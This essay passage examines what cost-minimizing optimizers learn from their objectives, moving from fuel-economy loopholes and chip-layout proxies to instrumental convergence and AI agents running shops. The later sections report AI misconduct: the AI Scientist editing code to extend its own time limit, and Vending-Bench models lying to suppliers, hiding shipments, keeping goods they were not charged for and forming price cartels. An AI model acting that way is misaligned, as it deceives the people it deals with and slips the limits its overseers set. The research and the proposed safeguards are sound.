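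Regulators can close a loophole by changing the rule. High (2018), in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*, reports research showing that a flat standard with credit trading would cost less and work better than footprint-based targets. Under a flat standard, a carmaker can't lower its target by enlarging a car, and trading lets companies that make large vehicles buy credits from those that can improve fuel economy more cheaply. But NHTSA adopted footprint targets because uniform ones had encouraged small, light cars, and a return to a flat standard could revive that problem unless regulators address crash risk separately. NHTSA has also proposed ending credit trading between manufacturers, which it says produced a windfall for companies that make only electric vehicles.

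Human reviewers can consider a rule's purpose, which an optimizer doesn't need to represent to work with prices and constraints. They might question a car whose extra size exists only to lower its target. Such cases can be hard to recognize, as with the LaCrosse, because a few more inches of wheelbase look like an ordinary design decision. Reviewers who work for the carmaker may also have little reason to object to a legal saving.

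A reviewer could more easily see how the rule affects the design if the developer ran the optimizer twice, once with the rule and once without it. Any feature that appears only in the run with the rule is a response to it. If that feature makes the car more efficient, the rule is probably working as intended, but if it only makes the car longer, the reviewer should look more closely. If the optimizer has to keep the footprint fixed, the shadow price of that limit measures how much the carmaker could save by making the car bigger. Comparing the shadow price between the two runs shows how much of the saving comes from the rule.

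All these remedies rely on people, rather than the optimizer, to understand the rule's purpose. A developer could instead train the optimizer to recognize what regulators want and avoid designs that would defeat it. Such a system might exploit fewer rules by accident, but because it would have to model people's intentions, it would also be better at finding designs that only look compliant to a reviewer. This danger led Kumar and Garrabrant to favor systems without human models.

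An optimizer under a footprint target or a sulfur limit has the cost of each way to comply and a formula for the rule, and can calculate how much a looser rule would save. Someone with the same data could work out which design features the rule encourages and, with damage estimates, identify harms that the cost function leaves out. The optimizer has no information about why the rule exists, whether regulators are about to change it, or who bears the unpriced harms.

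## Chip layout, aircraft weight and physical quantities in place of prices

A developer who wants to keep economics out of an optimizer could remove money from its cost function. The program would then minimize a physical proxy such as mass, energy, wire length or number of parts. Tariffs and wages don't change the mass of a bracket, so a program that minimizes mass seems to have no way to learn about them. The idea resembles Neurath's planning in kind, but uses a single measure.

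### The price of a kilogram saved

Suppose a workshop can make a bracket from 1.00 kg of steel, 0.55 kg of aluminium or 0.45 kg of titanium. The example uses invented prices and counts only the cost of the metal. If each kilogram saved is worth *v* dollars to the buyer, the best bracket minimizes metal cost + *v* × mass.

| Metal | Mass | Metal cost | Total if *v* = $2 | Total if *v* = $50 | Total if *v* = $200 |
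|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.00 kg | $1.00 | $3.00 | $51.00 | $201.00 |
| Aluminium | 0.55 kg | $2.20 | $3.30 | $29.70 | $112.20 |
| Titanium | 0.45 kg | $13.50 | $14.40 | $36.00 | $103.50 |

Minimizing mass selects titanium and minimizing cost selects steel, so neither selects aluminium, which is only 100 grams heavier than titanium and $11.30 cheaper. Aluminium is the best choice when *v*, the dollar value of saving a kilogram, is between $1.20/0.45 = $2.67 and $11.30/0.10 = $113. Steel is better below that range, and titanium is better above it. Removing money from the objective and minimizing mass alone is therefore equivalent to setting *v* so high that cost doesn't matter.

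The mass-minimizing program takes no account of markets, so it would choose titanium even during a strike, under a tariff, or when no supplier could deliver any. But an analyst who knew the metal prices and saw a company choose aluminium could infer that the company values each kilogram saved at between $2.67 and $113.

### Why aircraft designers minimize weight

Mass is a better proxy for cost in aircraft, because a heavier airplane burns more fuel. Suppose each extra kilogram burns 0.03 kg of fuel per hour, the airplane flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, and fuel costs $0.80 a kilogram. Removing a kilogram then saves $72 a year, or $1,440 in total. An airline that discounts future savings at 8% a year would value that total at about $707 today.

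An invented wing panel shows how this affects a design. Stiffeners, the ribs that keep a panel from buckling, allow a thinner skin but add their own mass. With *n* stiffeners, the panel weighs 20 + *n* + 64/*n* kilograms, and each stiffener adds $150 to its manufacturing cost.

| Stiffeners | Mass of panel | Cost per kilogram saved by the last stiffener |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.00 kg | $35 |
| 5 | 37.80 kg | $68 |
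| 6 | 36.67 kg | $132 |
| 7 | 36.14 kg | $286 |
| 8 | 36.00 kg | $1,050 |

Minimizing the panel's mass gives a design with eight stiffeners, because a ninth would make the panel heavier. Minimizing lifetime cost without discounting gives the same number. At a discount rate of 8%, the cheapest panel has seven stiffeners, or six if the airplane flies only 1,000 hours a year. Interest rates and demand for flights therefore change which panel is cheapest but not which is lightest.

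Minimizing mass instead of cost causes only a small error for the busy airplane, where using eight stiffeners instead of seven wastes about $49 a panel at 8%. The error is larger for a bracket bolted to a workshop wall, where choosing titanium makes the metal 13.5 times as expensive. Mass works well as a proxy for cost where people place a high value on saving it. A developer who picks mass for aircraft and another objective for pump brackets is using economic knowledge that isn't in the program.

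### Counting parts and energy

Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst's design-for-assembly method uses the number of parts as a guide to cost. For each part, a designer asks whether it must move relative to the parts already assembled, be made of a different material, or be separate so that the product can be put together. A part that meets none of these conditions is a candidate for removal. The method then compares the actual assembly time with an ideal time of about three seconds per necessary part.

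A cover held to a base by four screws takes 40 seconds to assemble. Only the base and cover are necessary, so the design scores 2 × 3/40, or 15%. A version with a snap-fit cover takes eight seconds to assemble and scores 75%. The 32 seconds of labor it saves are worth 32 cents at $36 an hour but less than 3 cents at $3 an hour. If the snap-fit cover needs a mold that adds 20 cents to each unit, it saves money only at the higher wage, but a program that minimizes part count chooses it at either wage.

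Using energy as a proxy for cost can lead to similar mistakes. Suppose an electric furnace can do a job with 100 megawatt-hours in the evening at $80 each, or with 102 at night at $30 each. A program that minimizes energy will choose the evening and spend $8,000 instead of $3,060, because it has no information that power is scarce in the evening.

### The proxy cost of a chip layout

Chip designers use physical proxies mainly because the quantities they care about take too long to measure. They want a fast, small layout that uses little power. A chip can contain billions of standard cells, which are tiny circuits such as logic gates, and a smaller number of large blocks called macros, such as memories. The position of the macros strongly affects everything placed or wired afterwards.

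*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that produces layouts in under six hours. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Ideally, commercial design software would supply the reward, but *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) explains that this software takes many hours to evaluate one layout and that learning requires hundreds of thousands of examples. At one layout a day, 100,000 evaluations in sequence would take about 270 years. The researchers therefore wanted a substitute reward that could be computed in a few milliseconds.

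The system works in three steps:

1. The program places the macros one at a time on a grid, starting with the largest.
2. A simpler method places clusters of standard cells, treating the connections as springs that pull components together and pushing overlapping components apart.
3. The program calculates the layout's proxy cost and receives a higher reward the lower that cost is. It gets no reward before this point.

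In the version that Google released, the cost is

proxy cost = wire length + γ × density + λ × congestion

The estimated wire length of each connection is half the perimeter of the smallest box that contains its endpoints. For endpoints at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the box is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Density measures how full the fullest tenth of the grid squares are, and congestion measures how heavily wires would use the available space in the most crowded places. The formula requires the sizes of the components, their connections and the space for wires, but no prices.

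### How well the proxy predicts a finished chip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested Google's released system against other methods in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They completed each layout with commercial software and measured the result. The table gives figures for one processor, BlackParrot, in a 45-nanometer manufacturing process, taken from their updated study, which a journal accepted in December 2025. A signal is late if it arrives after the chip's clock requires it, so less lateness means a faster chip.

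| Source of layout | Proxy cost | Wire after routing | Power | Latest signal | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 230 ps | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 230 ps | 1,487 ns |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 144 ps | 356 ns |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 4.82 W | 205 ps | 1,203 ns |
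| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 4.49 W | 191 ps | 868 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 97 ps | 322 ns |

Simulated annealing, which tries random changes and tends to keep those that lower the cost, had the lowest proxy cost but the most total lateness, while the human expert had the highest proxy cost and the least lateness. The mismatch is less extreme on some of the study's other chips.

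For a more systematic test, Cheng and colleagues collected 30 AlphaChip layouts of another processor, all with proxy costs below 1.0. They calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures always agree on which of two layouts is better, −1 if they always disagree, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with the proxy cost was 0.40 for routed wire length and 0.32 for power, but only 0.06 for area, 0.05 for the lateness of the latest signal and 0.09 for total lateness. Ignoring ties, the layout with the lower proxy cost also has less wire about 70% of the time and less total lateness about 55% of the time. With only 30 layouts, chance could easily produce the correlations for area and lateness.

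In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) found much the same across ten circuits. They produced 20 layouts of each circuit by changing the settings of one placement program, then compared estimates made at different stages with how late the latest signal arrived in the finished design.

| Estimate | Average rank correlation with final result | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | −0.03 | Under 0.01 |
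| Timing before the clock is wired | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock is wired | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after approximate routing of all wires | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Finished design | 1 | 3.7 |

Wire length was almost useless for ranking these layouts by speed, while a 12-minute estimate was nearly as good as the full calculation. Chen and Han also cite ChiPBench, an earlier benchmark in which all six AI placement methods did worse on the finished chip than a conventional program that uses the structure of the design.

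Other researchers defend wire length, the traditional proxy. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) states that it "tightly correlates" with timing and power, and Mirhoseini and colleagues also cited a correlation with timing and power to justify using it. Both views may be partly right. Wire length probably separates a reasonable layout from a random one, but the two negative studies compared layouts that were already reasonable. Much of an optimizer's search is among such layouts, where wire length gives the least guidance.

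### The dispute over Google's results

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reject the 2023 assessment. They object that it skipped pre-training on other chips, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and tested outdated manufacturing technology. They also call its study of the proxy flawed. Google had used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. *Nature* investigated the original paper and in 2024 published an addendum that, according to Goldie and colleagues, upheld the work.

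Cheng and colleagues answered several of these objections in their updated assessment. They used the pre-trained model Google had since released, ran 256 collection processes, doubled the training iterations and added designs for 7-nanometer processes. Annealing still had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases. On BlackParrot, annealing used 896 processor-hours and AlphaChip used 21,507. Human experts did better overall than AlphaChip in five of six cases involving large designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the original claims.

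Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that AlphaChip can produce workable designs, since a poor layout would damage an expensive product. It is weaker evidence that the proxy ranks layouts correctly, because engineers can check the candidates with full design software and discard the bad ones. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to persuade the chip team to trust the layouts. In the public comparisons, annealing generally did better on proxy cost, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in six of the nine cases. A lower proxy cost therefore doesn't establish which method makes faster chips, and this limitation applies to any program that minimizes the proxy.

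### Weights that act as prices

People also have to choose the weights for a proxy with several terms. According to Cheng and colleagues, the *Nature* paper gives weights of 0.01 for both density and congestion. The released code uses 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both. Switching between two of these choices changes which BlackParrot layout scores best.

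| | Pre-trained AlphaChip | Commercial tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| Density | 0.755 | 0.882 |
| Congestion | 1.053 | 1.066 |
| Proxy cost with both weights at 0.5 | 0.970 | 1.024 |
| Proxy cost with both weights at 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.069 |

The commercial tool's layout scores better if the common weight is below about 0.114, and AlphaChip's scores better if it is above. Changing the weight changes how much wire length counts relative to density and congestion, but leaves both layouts the same.

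A program that minimizes *A* + λ*B* will accept an extra unit of *A* whenever that removes more than 1/λ units of *B*. A buyer uses the ratio of two prices in the same way. If a unit of *A* costs its owner *p* dollars and a unit of *B* costs *q*, the λ that minimizes the owner's cost is *q*/*p*. A developer who sets λ well has put a price ratio into the program, even if no dollar figure appears in it. With *k* quantities, *k* − 1 such ratios are enough. Replacing a weighted term with a hard limit still implies a ratio when the limit is binding, because a binding limit has a shadow price.

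These weights can reflect a good deal about a market. Mirhoseini and colleagues suggest adjusting them for chips where speed or power matters most, and *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) likewise sets the congestion weight according to the chip. A company might care more about power use in a phone chip because customers dislike short battery life. The optimizer would receive only a slightly different λ, with no information about batteries or customers. An outsider might guess at the company's priorities by comparing the weights for many products, but engineers might have chosen those weights because they made training go more smoothly.

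### Better proxies and the return of human models

A proxy can be more accurate without containing any economics. Chen and Han trained a neural network on layouts and the timing estimates made after approximate routing, then used its predictions to move components. On five circuits outside its training data, the latest signal was 22% less late on average than with the conventional program, and total lateness fell by 51%. The network represents how design software will wire a chip and how fast the result will be, both of which are physical. *DiversePlace* (2026) keeps the usual wire-length proxy but produces a set of different layouts with similar scores, so that more accurate tests can be used later to choose among them.

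Other improvements do give the optimizer information about people. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from layouts by human experts. The learned reward could capture considerations that a simple formula omits, such as power delivery, but it would also be a narrow model of humans because it represents what experts prefer. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses a general vision-language model, trained on both images and text, to guide the placement of macros. Such a model has learned about much more than chips, regardless of which quantity it is used to minimize.

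The industry is also moving toward general models. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI. AlphaChip's creators founded Ricursive Intelligence, which was valued at $4 billion according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model it trained from scratch to power its chip design platform. Using wire length instead of prices limits what an optimizer learns from its objective, but a language model still has everything it learned from text.

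An optimizer that minimizes a physical proxy has data on the masses, sizes or connections of a design's parts, along with any weights or limits that people chose. Someone with the same data and a list of market prices could estimate how much the designers value saving a kilogram, and the weights in a chip's cost function might suggest what its maker cares about most. The optimizer has no information about wages, scarcity or law, and often has too little about the speed or cost that the proxy stands for.

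## AI agents that run shops and the step from saving money to acquiring it

A dollar saved on a bracket can buy steel, computing time, legal advice or almost any other resource, while a kilogram saved on a wing panel is useful only in an airplane. This raises a concern about cost-minimizing programs that is separate from what they learn from prices. A system that learns to save money might begin to reason about acquiring resources in general, and then about the people who hold them.

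Money is barely fungible for the bracket program. The program can exchange dollars only for the steel, aluminium and machine time on its price list, and it can't use the savings from one bracket for anything else. Whether the program could go from cutting costs to seeking wealth depends on what it is scored on and what it can do.

### Three objectives stated in money

Write *C*(*d*) for the cost of a design *d*, *P*(*d*) for its performance and *R*(*d*) for the revenue it brings in. Engineers and businesses commonly give programs one of these objectives:

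cost: minimize *C*(*d*), where *d* must meet a fixed specification
performance: maximize *P*(*d*), where *C*(*d*) ≤ *B*
profit: maximize *R*(*d*) − *C*(*d*)

A program that minimizes cost can stop once it has found the cheapest bracket that holds the pump, because more money wouldn't change the design. A program that maximizes performance within a budget *B* could always use more money. If *V*(*B*) is the best performance that *B* dollars can buy, the value of an extra dollar is d*V*/d*B*, the shadow price of the budget.

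Suppose (the figures are invented) that the best bracket for *B* dollars holds 20√*B* kilograms. With a budget of $9 it holds 60 kg, and d*V*/d*B* is about 3.3 kg per dollar. With $16 it holds 80 kg, and d*V*/d*B* is 2.5. The program can calculate these values without being able to act on them. If some action *a* adds *g*(*a*) dollars to the budget and costs *k*(*a*) in performance, it is worth taking when

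*V*(*B* + *g*(*a*)) − *V*(*B*) > *k*(*a*)

If *g*(*a*) is zero for every available action, the value of an extra dollar never affects a decision, however high that value is. But if the program can email a manager to ask for another $7, the email is worth up to 20 kg.

The AI Scientist, a research system that Lu and colleagues described in 2024, did something similar with time. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit was set in code that the system could change, so it was able to enlarge its own time budget.

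Saving on one job can also enlarge the budget for the next. If the workshop lets the program carry over unspent money, the program has a reason to spend less on an unimportant bracket so that it can spend more on an important one.

### From a smaller bill to an income

Counting revenue as negative cost turns cost minimization into profit maximization, because the design that minimizes *C* − *R* also maximizes *R* − *C*. This can happen without anyone deciding to build a trading program. Suppose a factory adds a battery to its electric furnace. In hour *t* the furnace uses *L*ₜ megawatt-hours (MWh), the battery charges by *y*ₜ and discharges by *x*ₜ, and the price is *p*ₜ. The electricity bill is

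Σ *p*ₜ(*L*ₜ + *y*ₜ − *x*ₜ) = Σ *p*ₜ*L*ₜ − Σ *p*ₜ(*x*ₜ − *y*ₜ)

If the furnace's schedule is fixed, the first sum on the right is fixed too. The second sum is the profit from trading electricity, so minimizing the bill means maximizing that profit.

The only remaining safeguard is a rule against selling power to the grid. Suppose the furnace needs 10 MWh in the evening, when power costs $80 per MWh, and the battery loses no energy and can charge at night for $30 per MWh.

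| Battery size | Bill if the factory can't sell power | Bill if it can |
|---|---|---|
| No battery | $800 | $800 |
| 10 MWh | $300 | $300 |
| 15 MWh | $300 | $50 |
| 30 MWh | $300 | −$700 |

Without sales, storage beyond 10 MWh does not lower the electricity bill. Once sales are allowed, each extra MWh earns $50 a day as long as the trades are too small to move prices. If the program could also buy batteries, the same objective of minimizing the bill would keep favoring more storage.

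### The argument from instrumental convergence

This concern is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), also listed resource acquisition among the goals that a wide range of agents would share. Omohundro treated acquiring resources and using them efficiently as parts of a single drive, but a design optimizer can use resources efficiently without seeking more of them.

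Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized a version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. Roughly, a choice that leaves the agent with more options than another is optimal under at least half of the possible ways to rearrange the rewards among the states.

In a simple example, an agent ends in state A without money but can choose among B, C and D with it. If each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, the best of the four states requires money three times out of four. The agent can expect a reward of 1/2 without money and 3/4 with it. If money gives access to *k* states, the expected reward is *k*/(*k* + 1). Fungibility therefore increases the value of money, but the first few options account for most of the gain.

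The theorem applies to most possible reward functions, but an engineer chooses a specific one. A reward function that subtracts for each dollar spent and adds nothing for dollars kept isn't typical. The theorem also requires that some choice lead to more options, and all of the bracket program's choices lead to brackets. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents can only partly observe most real tasks.

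The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow finds that even rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean toward choices that leave them more choices later, but finds no separate tendency to acquire resources. On this account, money matters to an agent only to the extent that it opens up choices, which again depends on what the agent can do with it.

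In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a limited goal does not necessarily make an agent safe. In his example, an AI system told to make exactly one million paperclips never becomes completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using resources to check. A cost minimizer can also use too much of any resource that its cost function leaves out. If the bracket program's cost function omits computing time, a longer search that might save another cent is always worthwhile, so a program that uses steel sparingly still has a reason to use all the computing time it can get.

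### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best available evidence about agents that can both earn and spend comes from language models that run shops. The AI safety company Andon Labs began testing them with Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a model operates a simulated vending machine. Each task is easy, but the models often performed worse over long runs. Backlund and Petersson describe acquiring capital and managing resources as capabilities that can be used for good or harm.

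Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if the model misses payments for more than ten days in a row. Its instructions state that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

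The table combines results from Andon Labs with those in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
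| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000, so even the best model could do much better. It reports that the most successful models work steadily all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Success therefore depends heavily on dealing with other parties.

Fable 5.2 suspected that it was in a test. 新智元 reports that it recalled a paper on the benchmark and wrote that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. A battery's owner has to estimate this kind of relationship from trades, but Fable 5.2 had learned it from its training text. It still did poorly. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

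The score also omits computing fees. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting the fees would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. As with the bracket program, whose computing time was free, the models have no financial incentive to use less computing time.

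### Conduct toward suppliers, customers and rivals

Several of the models deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had been paying by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the competitor matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

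These lies saved money on purchases, so they would also have helped a program told only to stock the machine as cheaply as possible. Whether a program can communicate with suppliers therefore matters more here than whether its goal is to save money or to acquire it.

Customers also fared badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the benchmark in which several models compete at the same location.

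Competition also let the models fix prices. Futurism describes an earlier Arena game in which Claude helped raise the price of bottled water to $3, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they badly needed stock. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a later set of games, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi, and that it noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law.

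Opus 5 returned to similar schemes despite knowing the law. Its successor, Opus 5.5, had much the same task and incentive but rejected collusion each of the roughly 30 times it considered it. Training evidently affects how a model pursues money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes similar unevenness in a model that lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

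Deception is one way for an agent to get lower prices, but a model can do very well without it. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the second-highest balance in the table. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), however, describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 in solo runs, and its refusal to join cartels can't explain the difference because those runs had no rivals to collude with.

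These results are weaker evidence about how models behave by default. Andon Labs designs the environment to give models incentives to misbehave without prompting them to do so, according to slides published by AI Engineer (2026). The models also know a lot about business from their training, and some recognize the simulation. Most importantly, they are instructed to maximize their balance, so the benchmark starts with the profit objective and can't show an agent moving from saving money to acquiring it.

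Researchers could test for that move with a modified version that tells the model to keep the machine stocked at the lowest possible cost, leaves it every tool it has now, and checks whether it starts looking for income. No published experiment appears to have done this. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer benchmarks in which agents run online stores or a supermarket, but those also score a business mainly by how much money it makes.

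### Shops with real money

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the shop and could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions to generate profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch chocolate milk, but Anthropic concluded in June that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

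Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes how Claudius lost money, at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In a second phase, with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities, weeks with negative margins mostly disappeared. Claudius still made some legal errors. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a price fixed in advance until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. A cost minimizer would value such a contract for its certainty and could not learn from prices why it was illegal.

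The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also describes manipulation by customers as a continuing problem. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a similar agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Agents in simulations cheated their suppliers, but those running real shops lost money to persuasive customers. An agent that pursues a high balance can be good at exploiting people's trust and still fail to recognize when customers are exploiting it.

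*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next experiment was a marketplace. Andon Labs has meanwhile opened larger businesses. It gave an agent a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, which drew plenty of customers in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs's store in San Francisco was losing money in September.

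The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gave three models the most freedom. Each model invented and ran five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. The businesses ran for 77 hours starting November 30, 2026, and all of them lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

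In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little. It bought only $65 of advertising per business, and it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 sold energy-code reports and funeral programs, but its advertising cost more than the sales brought in. When none of the available ventures is profitable, minimizing cost maximizes profit, so a profit-seeking agent can look like a saver until a good opportunity appears. The sample is small and three days is a short time to build a business, but the result is a reason not to judge an agent's objective from its thrift.

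### Agents that know their budget

Much of the research on cost-aware AI involves agents that can spend money but not earn it. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent each question to a cheap language model first and tried a more expensive one only if a scoring program rated the answer as unreliable. This matched the accuracy of GPT-4, the best model they tested, at up to 98% lower cost.

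*Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied web-search agents with a limited number of searches and page visits. Raising the limit alone did little to improve their answers, which means *V*(*B*) in the earlier formula had become nearly flat. The agents did better when the researchers gave them a running count of what they had left, which helped them plan whether to pursue a promising lead or try another. Nothing in the results suggests that knowing the budget made them seek a larger one.

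This supports the view that awareness of cost mainly produces thrift, but the support is limited because the agents had no way to enlarge their budgets. The AI Scientist had a way to extend its time limit and tried to use it. The two results are consistent if an agent's behavior depends on whether it has a way to get more.

### Keeping a design optimizer a saver

A design optimizer with no bank account, no suppliers to negotiate with or deceive, and no general training to teach it about cartels or advertising lacks nearly everything the shop agents used. But the incentive carries over. If its developer adds the missing actions, the objective may reward their use, and a system that learns from experience could discover them by trial and error.

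Several design choices keep those actions out:

1. Fix the specification and leave revenue out of the objective, or cap it, as the furnace's ban on selling power does.
2. Set the budget outside the program, where the program can't change it, and don't carry unspent money over between jobs.
3. Charge the program for computing time and put a firm limit on it.
4. Let the program output designs, and leave orders and payments to people or to separate software.
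5. Have someone else request quotes, and only for parts that the company may really buy.

The system that designed a rocket engine mount asks suppliers for bids on trial parts, which is a legitimate way to learn their costs. But if a supplier quotes less per part for large orders, a system trained to reduce cost over many projects could learn to request a quote for a thousand parts and then order ten. It could learn this from a record of which requests led to lower quotes, without any concept of lying.

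These limits apply only to the program, and its owner may still be maximizing profit. A manufacturer that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its software earns the most is selecting for profit, even if each version only minimizes cost. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this kind of selection to be much weaker than direct optimization. Such selection would matter more if the software could affect revenue, for example by choosing parts that only the manufacturer can replace.

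An optimizer built on a language model is harder to limit to saving money, because the model already contains information about accounts, loans and negotiation. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on restricting its actions. The bracket program is also limited by its lack of this information, and could not compose a useful email even if it had an account.

A shop agent has records of its balance, its suppliers' quotes and its sales, and it has what its language model learned from text about business and law. Someone with its records could work out how strongly demand responds to price and how far each supplier will bargain. The agent can't reliably tell an honest customer from a manipulative one, and it doesn't always know whether the people it deals with are real.
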